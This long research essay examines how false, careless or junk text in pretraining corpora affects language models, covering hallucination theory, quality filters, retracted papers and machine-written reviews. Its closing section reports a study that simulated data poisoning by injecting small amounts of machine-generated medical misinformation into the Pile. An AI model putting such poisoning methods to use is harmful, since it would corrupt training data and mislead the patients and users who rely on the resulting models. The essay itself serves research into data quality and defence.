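Careless reviews should harm a model more than scrambled pages do. Mohri and colleagues hypothesise that a change in the kinds of text a language model is trained on does little harm, but a change in what follows a given text does real damage. Their example of the second is a model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. Scrambled pages teach a model how to continue scrambled words, which hardly matters when someone gives it a proper paper, whereas a false complaint paired with a proper paper changes what the model predicts will follow a proper paper.

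They support this with a small mathematical result, Proposition 7.1, which they offer as an after-the-fact explanation of experiments in which large models eventually did better on unfiltered web text than on filtered text. The result concerns a very simple model that predicts an output Y by multiplying an input X by a matrix UVᵀ. The rank r of this matrix limits how many independent patterns it can hold, so rank stands in for model size. The data come from k tasks, each with one pattern linking inputs to outputs, plus random noise ξ. Inputs from different tasks are orthogonal, which means that the input alone reveals which task it belongs to. The smallest average squared error that a matrix of rank r can achieve is then:

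> min E‖Y − UVᵀX‖² = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ + E‖ξ‖²

The σ's are the singular values, in decreasing order, of the matrix MΣ^½. M is the sum of the tasks' patterns, and Σ is the average of the tasks' input covariances, weighted by how common each task is. Roughly, each σ² measures how much of the predictable output one pattern accounts for, and some may be zero. A matrix of rank r keeps the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. Once r reaches k, the only error left is noise, which no model could predict.

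Suppose 60 per cent of documents are scrambled pages and 40 per cent are proper papers, with equally strong patterns and unrelated outputs. With suitable units, the two values of σ² are 0.6 and 0.4. A matrix of rank 1 uses all its capacity on the scrambled pages and has an extra error of 0.4, all on the papers. A matrix of rank 2 learns both patterns, so the scrambled pages cause no extra error.

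The assumption that inputs reveal their task fails when errors look like expert writing. Suppose nine in ten reports on a reading app are genuine and find a gain of 0 points, while the rest are fabricated and claim a gain of 10 points in otherwise identical text. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 1 point, which is wrong for both kinds of report. Its average squared error is 9, whatever the model's rank. A language model predicts words instead of averages, so it would state the fabricated gain about one time in ten. A larger model does better only if something in the text, such as the name of the journal, distinguishes genuine reports from fabricated ones.

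Careless reviews are harder to classify. A model may well recognise one after a few sentences, but it predicts each word only from the text before it. Mohri and colleagues point out that nobody can predict, before a document begins, whether its words will be scrambled. Similarly, a model about to write a review has the paper, which careful and careless reviewers would both have received, but may have nothing to indicate which kind to imitate. It will then start carelessly about as often as reviewers in the corpus did, and probably continue as it started. A label or a well-chosen prompt could supply the missing information if the model has learned to connect it with careful reviewing.

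The damage also depends on how common the errors are. In a brief check by Mohri and colleagues, which used a language model as the judge, web documents that supported the correct answers to questions in four academic subjects outnumbered those that refuted them by more than ten to one. Errors are probably more common in criticism than in textbook facts, given how many misinformed points experts have found in human reviews. The proposition describes a linear model with unlimited data, so it makes it plausible, but does not prove, that junk and expert-looking errors affect real language models differently.

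### False output from clean data

Even if a filter removed all false text from the training data, a language model would still hallucinate, meaning it would produce some plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as the details in a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why.

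The proof starts from an old statistical estimate. If half the items in a large sample appear only once, about half of future items will probably be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies on average, must therefore reserve about half its probability for posts it has never seen. It can't tell which unseen posts are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99 per cent probability over training sets, the bound is:

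> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that every training document is free of errors and contains at most one such fact, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

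Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a response as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on an equal mixture of valid responses and random errors, and show that:

> generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (most valid responses to any prompt ÷ fewest erroneous responses to any prompt) − miscalibration

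A model that can't tell valid responses from errors must produce errors, unless it is badly calibrated. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, conclude that removing errors from the corpus and adding examples of "I don't know" would not resolve most hallucinations. They also explain that false output reads well because grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that a model can learn, while one-off details follow no pattern. A model can surely learn the tone of an expert review in the same way. One would therefore expect a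 model trained on clean data to write fluent critiques with false content too.

None of this measures how much extra harm bad text does. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" as a further cause of error and expect higher error rates from realistic data, but they don't analyze it formally. That would be hard to do in the original framework. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, explains that a "fact" in the original is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. If that source includes careless reviewers, their false complaints count as facts, and a model that repeats them isn't hallucinating by that definition.

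Other theorists disagree about how much such limits matter. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses results from learning theory to argue that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its training data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. It argues that where hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm must be at fault. If so, the cause could be poor filtering, but it could also be too little data or a poor training method.

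More data will not necessarily solve the problem that Kalai and Vempala identified, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. But they don't regard hallucination as inevitable, because later training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also holds that a model can decline to answer, but it treats some hallucination as a by-product of generalising to new cases.

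### From facts to critiques

The bound based on facts seen once does not carry over to most critiques. A model has no source for an unpublished birthday, but it can check whether a supplied paper reports how many pupils dropped out. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors that contradict a supplied text, because a system that can check its output against the text can discard the mistakes.

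That reply depends on how well the system can check. The letter-counting example from Kalai and colleagues shows that a model can fail even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word and counts reliably. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data, and attribute the difference mainly to R1 being a better model for the task. If they are right, better reasoning can remove errors about a supplied text without any change to the filter.

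Their general theorem covers failures like this. We can apply it to the ablation example by treating each paper as a prompt with two possible responses, complaining or not complaining, only one of which is right. For two-way choices, the researchers prove that a model's generation error is at least as large as the error of the best classifier that can be built from models of its kind. For models that can't detect whether the ablation is there, that error is 30 per cent. So even if every training review were careful, such a model would respond wrongly to at least 30 per cent of papers. If it also complained as often as the reviewers did, it would respond wrongly to 42 per cent (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), counting both false complaints and missed ones.

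The bound is harder to apply to full reviews. A paper may deserve dozens of different objections, each with many possible wordings, and the bound is weak unless the possible errors greatly outnumber the valid responses. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any open-ended response with at least one falsehood as an error, which would make a review with nine sound objections and one false one as bad as a review with ten false ones. They note that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

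Some critiques also depend on knowledge from outside the paper. An objection that someone tried the same method years ago may rest on a detail that appears once in the corpus, and the bound could apply to that detail. But Kalai and Vempala expect most publications to appear several times, on CVs, web pages and reference lists, so they see no statistical reason why a model must invent titles. Models have often invented them anyway, and Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

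### Rewards for guessing

The theorems above describe base models, and later training can change how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right is still worth giving. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

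Kalai and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a safeguard in which a model answers each factual question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that makes the model more reliable. The experiment involved no training, so the claim that such scores shape models depends on how developers use them.

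The argument also applies to critiques if we treat silence about a possible fault as equivalent to "I don't know". Suppose a critic earns one point for each real fault it raises and loses L points for each false objection. An objection with probability p of being right is then worth raising if p exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). If only recall counts, L is zero and any objection that might be right is worth raising. Now suppose 30 per cent of papers lack an ablation and a model can't tell which ones. When L is zero, the model scores best by complaining about every paper, so 70 per cent of papers receive a false complaint, even if all its training reviews were careful. When L is one, it scores best by never complaining, because its 30 per cent chance of being right is below the 50 per cent threshold.

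Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt what the penalty is for a wrong answer. A review prompt could likewise set a three-point penalty for a false objection, so the model should raise only objections it thinks are more than 75 per cent likely to be right. In their tests on factual questions, models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points all four were still so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering.

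Critiques seldom come with an answer key, so their graders may also reward the wrong qualities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewards for length and confidence push a model towards detailed fabrication, and notes that language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer responses and to pass fluent errors as correct. Such a judge could score an objection that cites an invented table above an honest "I found no fault here". Later training can also correct some of the errors a model picked up from bad text, and Kalai and colleagues observe that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A grader can recognise those falsehoods without further reading, but would have to check the paper to recognise a false complaint about a missing ablation.

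## What scientific text passes the filters

Under Mohri and colleagues' formula, a filter improves a model's answers only if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. False or careless scientific writing is hard to filter this way because the most common filters evaluate a document by its first few hundred words.

### How a filter learns to score a page

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public collection of educational web pages. A large language model, Llama 3 70B, first scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria. Scoring the whole web this way would cost far too much, so the developers train a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to predict the large model's scores. The small model then scores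 every page, and the developers keep those that reach a threshold, typically 3 or 4.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a similar filter, which they built for a family of French and English models. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a small model on these labels. It could process 20,000 documents per second, and needed about 2,800 hours of processor time for 6.5 billion English documents. On 10,000 documents, it gave the same label as the large model 81 per cent of the time, and it rated only 77 of the 1,462 low-quality documents as high. The small model therefore reproduces the large model's judgements fairly well, including any mistakes in them.

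Both small models take at most 512 tokens as input, or perhaps 400 words. In a scientific paper, that usually covers the abstract and the start of the introduction. The paper on the reading app would be scored on text claiming that the app helps pupils of every ability, while the table that contradicts this claim would come thousands of words later. Even a perfect classifier couldn't detect the contradiction from the opening alone. Full papers often enter a corpus separately, under simpler rules, as the academic PDFs in Olmo 3 did, so these classifiers matter most for scientific text on ordinary web pages.

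Other filters learn from a trusted collection of text instead of ratings. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse filters that learn to tell documents in the trusted set from ordinary web pages. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its score for a document is:

> score = frequency in the trusted set ÷ (frequency in the trusted set + frequency on the web)

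Suppose explanatory articles make up 30 per cent of the trusted set and 10 per cent of the web, while worked physics problems make up 5 per cent of the trusted set and 0.5 per cent of the web. The articles score 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.75, and the physics problems score 5 ÷ (5 + 0.5), or 0.91. A strict filter would keep the physics problems first, although the trusted set contains six times as many articles. The filter selects text that is rare on the web as well as text that resembles the trusted set.

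Nait Saada and colleagues found the same tendency in practice. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus. The models generally got better at answering school science questions as selection got stricter. But they got better at predicting the trusted text only up to a point, and then got worse, for every trusted set except the one made up of the test questions themselves. With two of the sets, strict selection left the model worse at this than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text, and much less by finding text like the trusted set. A fabricated trial of the reading app might still score well, though, because tidy scientific prose is scarce on the web and may be common in a trusted set.

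The researchers also compared the filter's score with damage they could control, which they created by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on less damaged text mostly did better even at predicting the more damaged text. Ordering documents by the filter's score produced no such pattern. The researchers suggest that the score mainly captures similarity of style or subject.

### Style, subject and form

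If style affects a page's score, rewriting the page in a different style should change the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that pass only when rewritten, at a threshold of 3 |
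|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives the FineWeb-Edu share as about 7 per cent instead of 6. With a threshold of 4, the rewriting got about 1 per cent of pages past the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined, and science pages already had some of the highest scores before the rewriting.

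Some of the increase may be justified, because a rewrite without menus and advertisements could be better teaching material than the original page. The researchers also concede that automatic rewriting introduces some errors, and the experiment didn't use pages known to be false. It shows that presentation alone can reverse a filter's decision, which is a problem if people can make empty or false papers look right with little effort.

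The large model's ratings may be part of the cause. Three people scored each of 100 pages using the same criteria as Llama 3.1 70B, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, and the raters were master's students, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages. But if the large model's scores are too high, a small model trained on them will also score pages too high.

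Some filters also give high scores to text that looks like an exam. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among almost 100,000 web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (difficult science), which developers use to compare models. The classifier behind DCLM, another large public corpus, put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 per cent. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked these questions consistently high, but the researchers' own classifier did not noticeably favour them. The researchers think the training material explains the difference. The DCLM classifier was trained on machine-generated instructions and forum posts that explain things simply, and both often pair a short question with a direct answer.

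Keeping only the top 5 per cent of web pages by DCLM score makes any leaked benchmark questions about 20 times as common in the training text. Godey and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of MMLU questions appear word for word in the training text of OLMo 2, whose developers used the DCLM classifier, compared with 1 per cent for OLMo 1. Some of these matches are false positives, because a few questions are generic, such as those asking which of several statements is true.

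Developers usually judge a filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on the text it keeps, so a filter that lets benchmark answers through can look better than it is. A test of critiques would have the same problem if the training text included reviews of the test papers, because a model could repeat a reviewer's sound objection without finding the fault itself.

### Scoring factual accuracy

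A filter could try to score accuracy directly. Godey and colleagues included accuracy among their six criteria, but combined all six into one label. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) scored accuracy separately, alongside engagement, teaching structure and three measures of educational level. For each quality, GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of excerpts and chose the better one. For accuracy, that meant the excerpt that was more correct, precise and consistent, with fewer unsupported claims.

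The researchers then trained a smaller model to give each text a score of its own, such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

> probability that the judge prefers text B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

If B scores one point more than A, the predicted probability that GPT-4.1-mini prefers B is 73 per cent. In new pairs, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the higher-scoring text 91.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the six qualities.

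That figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, and Garrod and colleagues report no comparison with human-checked facts. If GPT-4.1-mini rates a fabricated result as accurate, the smaller model will probably learn to rate similar results the same way. The score also seems to partly reflect the type of text. Accuracy scores for preschool materials fell into two groups, and the researchers suspect that fairy tales and other fantasy explain the lower one. A fabricated trial lacks the fantasy elements that make a fairy tale obviously untrue.

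Garrod and colleagues used the scores to select from 322 million documents that had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter. They kept the 16 per cent that scored above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure. The median threshold for accuracy removes half the documents, however many are wrong, and an exact but dull methods section could fail on engagement. The scorer splits each document into 512-token pieces and averages their scores. This is better than scoring only the opening, but the abstract and the contradictory table in the reading-app paper would still be in different pieces, so the scorer would not compare them.

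### Retracted papers in a scientific corpus

A retraction gives evidence that a paper is unreliable without anyone having to judge its text. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers that is part of a larger training corpus called Dolma. Gracia compared the titles and years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 with those in the collection and found 12,651 matches. A check of 150 matches confirmed 145, which gives an estimate of about 12,229 retracted papers (95 per cent interval 11,694 to 12,470), or about a third of those searched for. In health and biology, the share is almost half.

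The Allen Institute for AI, which compiled peS2o, says this version contains about 39 million documents, so about one in 3,200 is a retracted paper. In a narrow field with few papers, a handful of retracted ones could noticeably affect a model's answers, because those answers depend mostly on training examples similar to the case at hand. Retracted papers would hardly matter if they were spread evenly over all subjects. The count also leaves out unreliable papers that had not been retracted by then. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that reports on retractions, cites analysts who estimate that the scientific literature contains hundreds of thousands of fake papers.

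Not every retracted paper is false. The retraction notices for Gracia's matches gave these reasons, sometimes several for one paper:

| Reason in the notice | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
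| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

A plagiarised paper may be accurate, since it copies someone else's work, and so may a paper that its authors published twice. The other categories contain more errors that look like expert work and would mislead a model about a field.

For 79 per cent of the retracted papers, Gracia found nothing in peS2o that mentioned the retraction, so models train on most of these faulty papers without a warning. The missing retraction notices could also have provided examples of grounded critique, because a notice concerns a particular paper and often follows an investigation of what went wrong.

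References sections are also missing from all but 3 of the 3,001 papers that Gracia checked. A model trained on peS2o would therefore learn from papers in which experts cite earlier work by a name or a number, but seldom with the full reference. This could teach it to write phrases such as "as earlier work has shown" without naming the work, though nobody seems to have tested that.

Because the lists were missing, Gracia used OpenAlex, an open index of publications, to check whether scientists still cite retracted papers. Of 397 retracted papers, 53 per cent had at least one citation dated a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and one paper had 637 of the 2,210 in total. Gracia confirmed the content of only 24 citations, of which 15 relied on the retracted results and none mentioned the retraction. These are too few to give a reliable rate, but they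 suggest how a false result can survive in later papers even after someone removes the original from a corpus.

Corrections to other official texts also fail to reach training data. In a legal dataset of EU acts, 95.5 per cent of the 2,082 errors Gracia could test were still uncorrected. In a random sample of 100, 46 affected something substantial, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. A sample of FineWeb, the web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, contained copies of at least 60 of 2,321 confirmed errors in Internet standards. One gives the code for a network message type as 51 when it should be 53. Only 2 of the 60 remained under a stricter rule for dating the corrections, mainly because the standards body had updated many records in 2019 for unrelated reasons.

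The audit has serious limits. Gracia is its only author and co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measuring tool and has filed patent applications. One AI model, Claude, did the readings and classifications, and the only human reviewer, a law student, checked a few legal examples and answers. Six of the study's quality checks failed, including the first check on matching retracted papers, which confirmed only 25 of 30 cases. Gracia kept the matching rule and measured its accuracy on the 150 new cases described above. The paper reports these failures and several wrong predictions. The estimate of retracted papers seems fairly solid because it rests on a simple title comparison with a measured error rate.

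### Machine-written papers and reviews

Future training text will include papers and reviews that people now write with the help of models. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 words associated with language models, such as "delve" and "pivotal". In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, the share of papers using some form of "underscore" rose from 3.6 per cent in 2022 to about 20 per cent in 2024.

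The words also began to appear together. Between 2022 and 2024, the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in the full text of papers rose from 0.032 to 0.449. One word can come into fashion by itself, but a group of words rising together within two years points to a common source. Kousha and Thelwall caution that they can't tell whether a model wrote a paper, edited it, or only influenced its human author's taste.

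According to earlier work by Kousha, 80 per cent of the acknowledgements that mention ChatGPT concern editing and proofreading. Improving the English of a sound study doesn't make it bad training text, and Kousha and Thelwall welcome the help that models give to researchers who aren't native English speakers. But careless authors can get the same help. If models polish good and bad papers alike, a filter that scores fluency can't separate them.

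Machine-written reviews are closer to ungrounded expert-style critique, and ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can collect them for training. Pangram Labs estimated that models had written 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Wu and colleagues cite a lower estimate for earlier conferences, but it covers text that models had substantially modified, so the two aren't directly comparable. GPTZero reported more than 100 fabricated citations in 51 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Both companies sell detection software, so they benefit if the problem looks large. GPTZero's claim is easier to verify because anyone can search for a cited paper, while Pangram's estimate depends on how often its detector is wrong.

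Du and colleagues found deficient sentences about twice as often in model reviews as in human ones. A machine-written review can still be well grounded, especially if the person who submits it has read the paper and corrected the draft. But unless newer models have closed the gap with human reviewers, public reviews will become worse examples of criticism as the machine-written share grows. None of the filters described above would detect this, since they have no access to the paper under review. They also don't look up citations, so a reference to a paper that doesn't exist would pass as easily as a real one.

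### A nonsense phrase that reached the models

Researchers have followed at least one error from scientific papers into language models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that describes no real technique. They traced it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software used to digitise the pages joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

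The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, this time probably through a mistranslation. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard method. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

Reviewers and editors had let the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" through. When Retraction Watch asked about a 2024 paper that claimed to have used the technique on bacterial cellulose, the publisher, Elsevier, replied that the journal's editor had accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", even though bacteria are not plants. Elsevier later issued a correction. If an editor with the full paper could accept the phrase, a small classifier that scores the opening for clarity and grammar is unlikely to reject it.

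Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently continued with the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but they could not inspect OpenAI's training text to confirm this. It is also unclear whether the models learned the phrase from the faulty scans, the later papers or both.

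GPT-3 came out in 2020, before most of the 22 papers, so it may have learned the phrase from very few documents, although the web could have held many copies of each. This makes it harder to dismiss retracted papers for being only 0.03 per cent of a corpus. The phrase also shows that recognisable junk can become an expert-looking error. It began as two columns run together, and authors later used it in fluent sentences. But the researchers prompted the models with text that made the phrase a likely continuation. They didn't test whether a model would use it unprompted, or recommend the technique when criticising a paper.

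### From exposure to effect

An audit can show that a corpus contains an error, and so that a model trained on the corpus was exposed to it, but not whether the error changed the model's behaviour. Gracia tried to link exposure to behaviour using corrected passages of EU law. The results may not apply to scientific papers or critiques of them.

In one test, five models answered 59 questions about corrected laws without access to the texts. Each question had a different answer in the original and corrected versions of the law. The models gave a clear answer matching one of the versions in 127 of 295 cases, and 57 of these (45 per cent) matched the original. The test had no comparison questions about passages that never needed correction, and a model that picked a version at random would have been wrong about as often.

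Gracia then showed the models both passages side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the models chose the corrected version 93 per cent of the time. The larger models were right 99 to 100 per cent of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65 per cent of the time.

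The labelled task was easy, since the label almost reveals the answer. Still, the contrast suggests that models can infer little from a passage's wording about whether it is the valid version, and that most can use this information when a label provides it. This fits the theoretical case in which labels on careful and careless reviews served in place of a filter. But Gracia put the labels in the prompt, and a model might not learn to use labels in its training text equally well.

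The most direct test of influence found no effect. It compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes the uncorrected EU acts, with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the errors from that collection, it should have given higher probability to the uncorrected wording more often than the general model did. Gracia had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points. Over 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model favoured the uncorrected wording in 53.0 per cent and the general model in 54.6 per cent. The difference is small enough to be chance and in the opposite direction from the prediction.

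Gracia accepts that the study therefore doesn't show that the models' answers come from the datasets it examined. The null result doesn't rule out an influence either. EU law is public, so the general model may already have seen the uncorrected acts on the web, in which case the comparison would have shown little difference even if those acts influenced the answers. To isolate the effect of an error, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without it in the training text.

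## Pretraining experiments with filtered, junk and false text

Several research groups have trained such matched models, but none seems to have varied the filter on scientific papers and measured how well the models' critiques are grounded. They measured how well models predict text, how many facts they store, how they score on standard tests, whether they write harmful medical statements, and what they choose after learning a false fact. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* has the closest training data. It filters papers loosely for extra pretraining and more strictly for fine-tuning, where further limits on length, structure and repetition help reduce the pool to 220,000. But the two sets enter training at different stages and in different forms, so comparing their effects wouldn't isolate the filter's effect.

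### Whether a large model still needs a filter

Mohri and colleagues wanted to know how good a model each collection of text could produce if computing cost were no object. They drew random samples of Common Crawl, from about 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each collection they varied the size of the model and the length of training, going over the same text many times if necessary, and compared the best results. On the smallest sample they tested five filters:

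| Filter | What it removes | Share of text kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier doesn't recognise as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that fail any of these rules or several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Also duplicates, and pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% |

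The model with 15 million parameters did worse on unfiltered text than on any of the first four selections, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with at least 330 million parameters, unfiltered text eventually beat all five filters, and it did so earlier in training for larger models. The best result, a loss of 3.37, came from a model with one billion parameters trained on unfiltered text. Loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a loss of 3.37 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 29.

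The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it may have produced worse results because there was too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore enlarged its selection to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb selection had, and unfiltered text still produced better results with a large enough model and enough training. But the filtered collections were always smaller than the unfiltered one, so these experiments don't cover the case where a developer replaces the rejected pages with an equal amount of good text.

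The result for all of Common Crawl is extrapolated from smaller samples. With a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat the RefinedWeb selection after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, about three passes over 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but showed no sign of ever doing so on the largest. The researchers fitted two scaling laws to these crossing points, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the text. Both predict that unfiltered text will beat RefinedWeb on the full 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training).

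Mohri and colleagues put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the crossover is about 2,000 times higher. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The laws fit the measured points closely, but the projection extends far beyond those points. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training a billion parameters on ten passes over 10 billion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a billionth of the compute projected for the crossover. The researchers expect filtering to remain important while computing power is the bottleneck, which by their numbers is still the case for today's largest models.

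They also deliberately added two kinds of junk: random strings drawn from 10,000 invented words, and additional web pages with the words in each page shuffled. The shuffled pages added up to eight times as much text as the original sample. The smallest model did worse with every mixture. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them at every amount except the highest, where it was still improving. Random strings mostly didn't help, but the gap between models trained with and without them shrank as the models grew. Shuffled pages can help because a shuffled sentence about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier words from which to detect shuffling.

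### What the loss leaves out

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, educational pages and machine-written texts, but loss depends on both fluency and truth. Suppose a sentence in a review has 20 tokens, and one of them, such as "reports" or "omits", decides whether the complaint is true. If a model's probability for the right token falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the sentence's total loss rises by log 9, or about 2.2. If each of the other 19 tokens also becomes about 12 per cent more probable, the total loss stays the same, though the model would now phrase the sentence better and get the fact wrong. The researchers also ran three easy question-answering tests, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trends. Neither the tests nor the loss measurements involve reading a paper.

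The study addresses truth only in the small check that found far more web pages supporting textbook answers than refuting them. The researchers searched Common Crawl for keywords from MMLU questions and used GPT-5-mini to judge each matching page. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

| Subject | Support the answer | Refute it | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
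| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Even in medical genetics, of the pages that supported or refuted the answer, only about 8 per cent refuted it. But textbook facts are a favourable case, because many pages repeat them. A new trial of a reading app may have only one report and a few summaries of it, so if the trial is fabricated, there are no accurate pages to outnumber the false ones.

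Mohri and colleagues found that large models tolerate bad web pages, but they accept that someone could construct harmful data, such as false content that looks identical to good text. They say only that they did not find much such data in Common Crawl. Their copy of Common Crawl predates 2023, so it probably contains little machine-written text. Their finding therefore isn't enough to show that large models also tolerate fabricated studies or careless reviews.

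### Small doses of false medical text

Alber and colleagues tested such an exception in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training collection, using machine-generated medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose researchers led the work, misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, add that blinded clinical reviewers judged the harm in passages the models wrote, and that the study included models trained without the false text for comparison.

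The common open benchmarks for medical models did not show which models had learned from the false text, so filtering experiments that rely on such benchmarks could miss this harm. NYU Langone does not say how much harm increased, so its account supports the claim that a tiny amount of false text can matter, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

Retracted papers make up about one in 3,200 documents in peS2o, about 30 times the one part in 100,000 injected in the medical experiment. The comparison is loose because many retracted papers aren't false, and because they cover many subjects while the injected text targeted particular medical topics.

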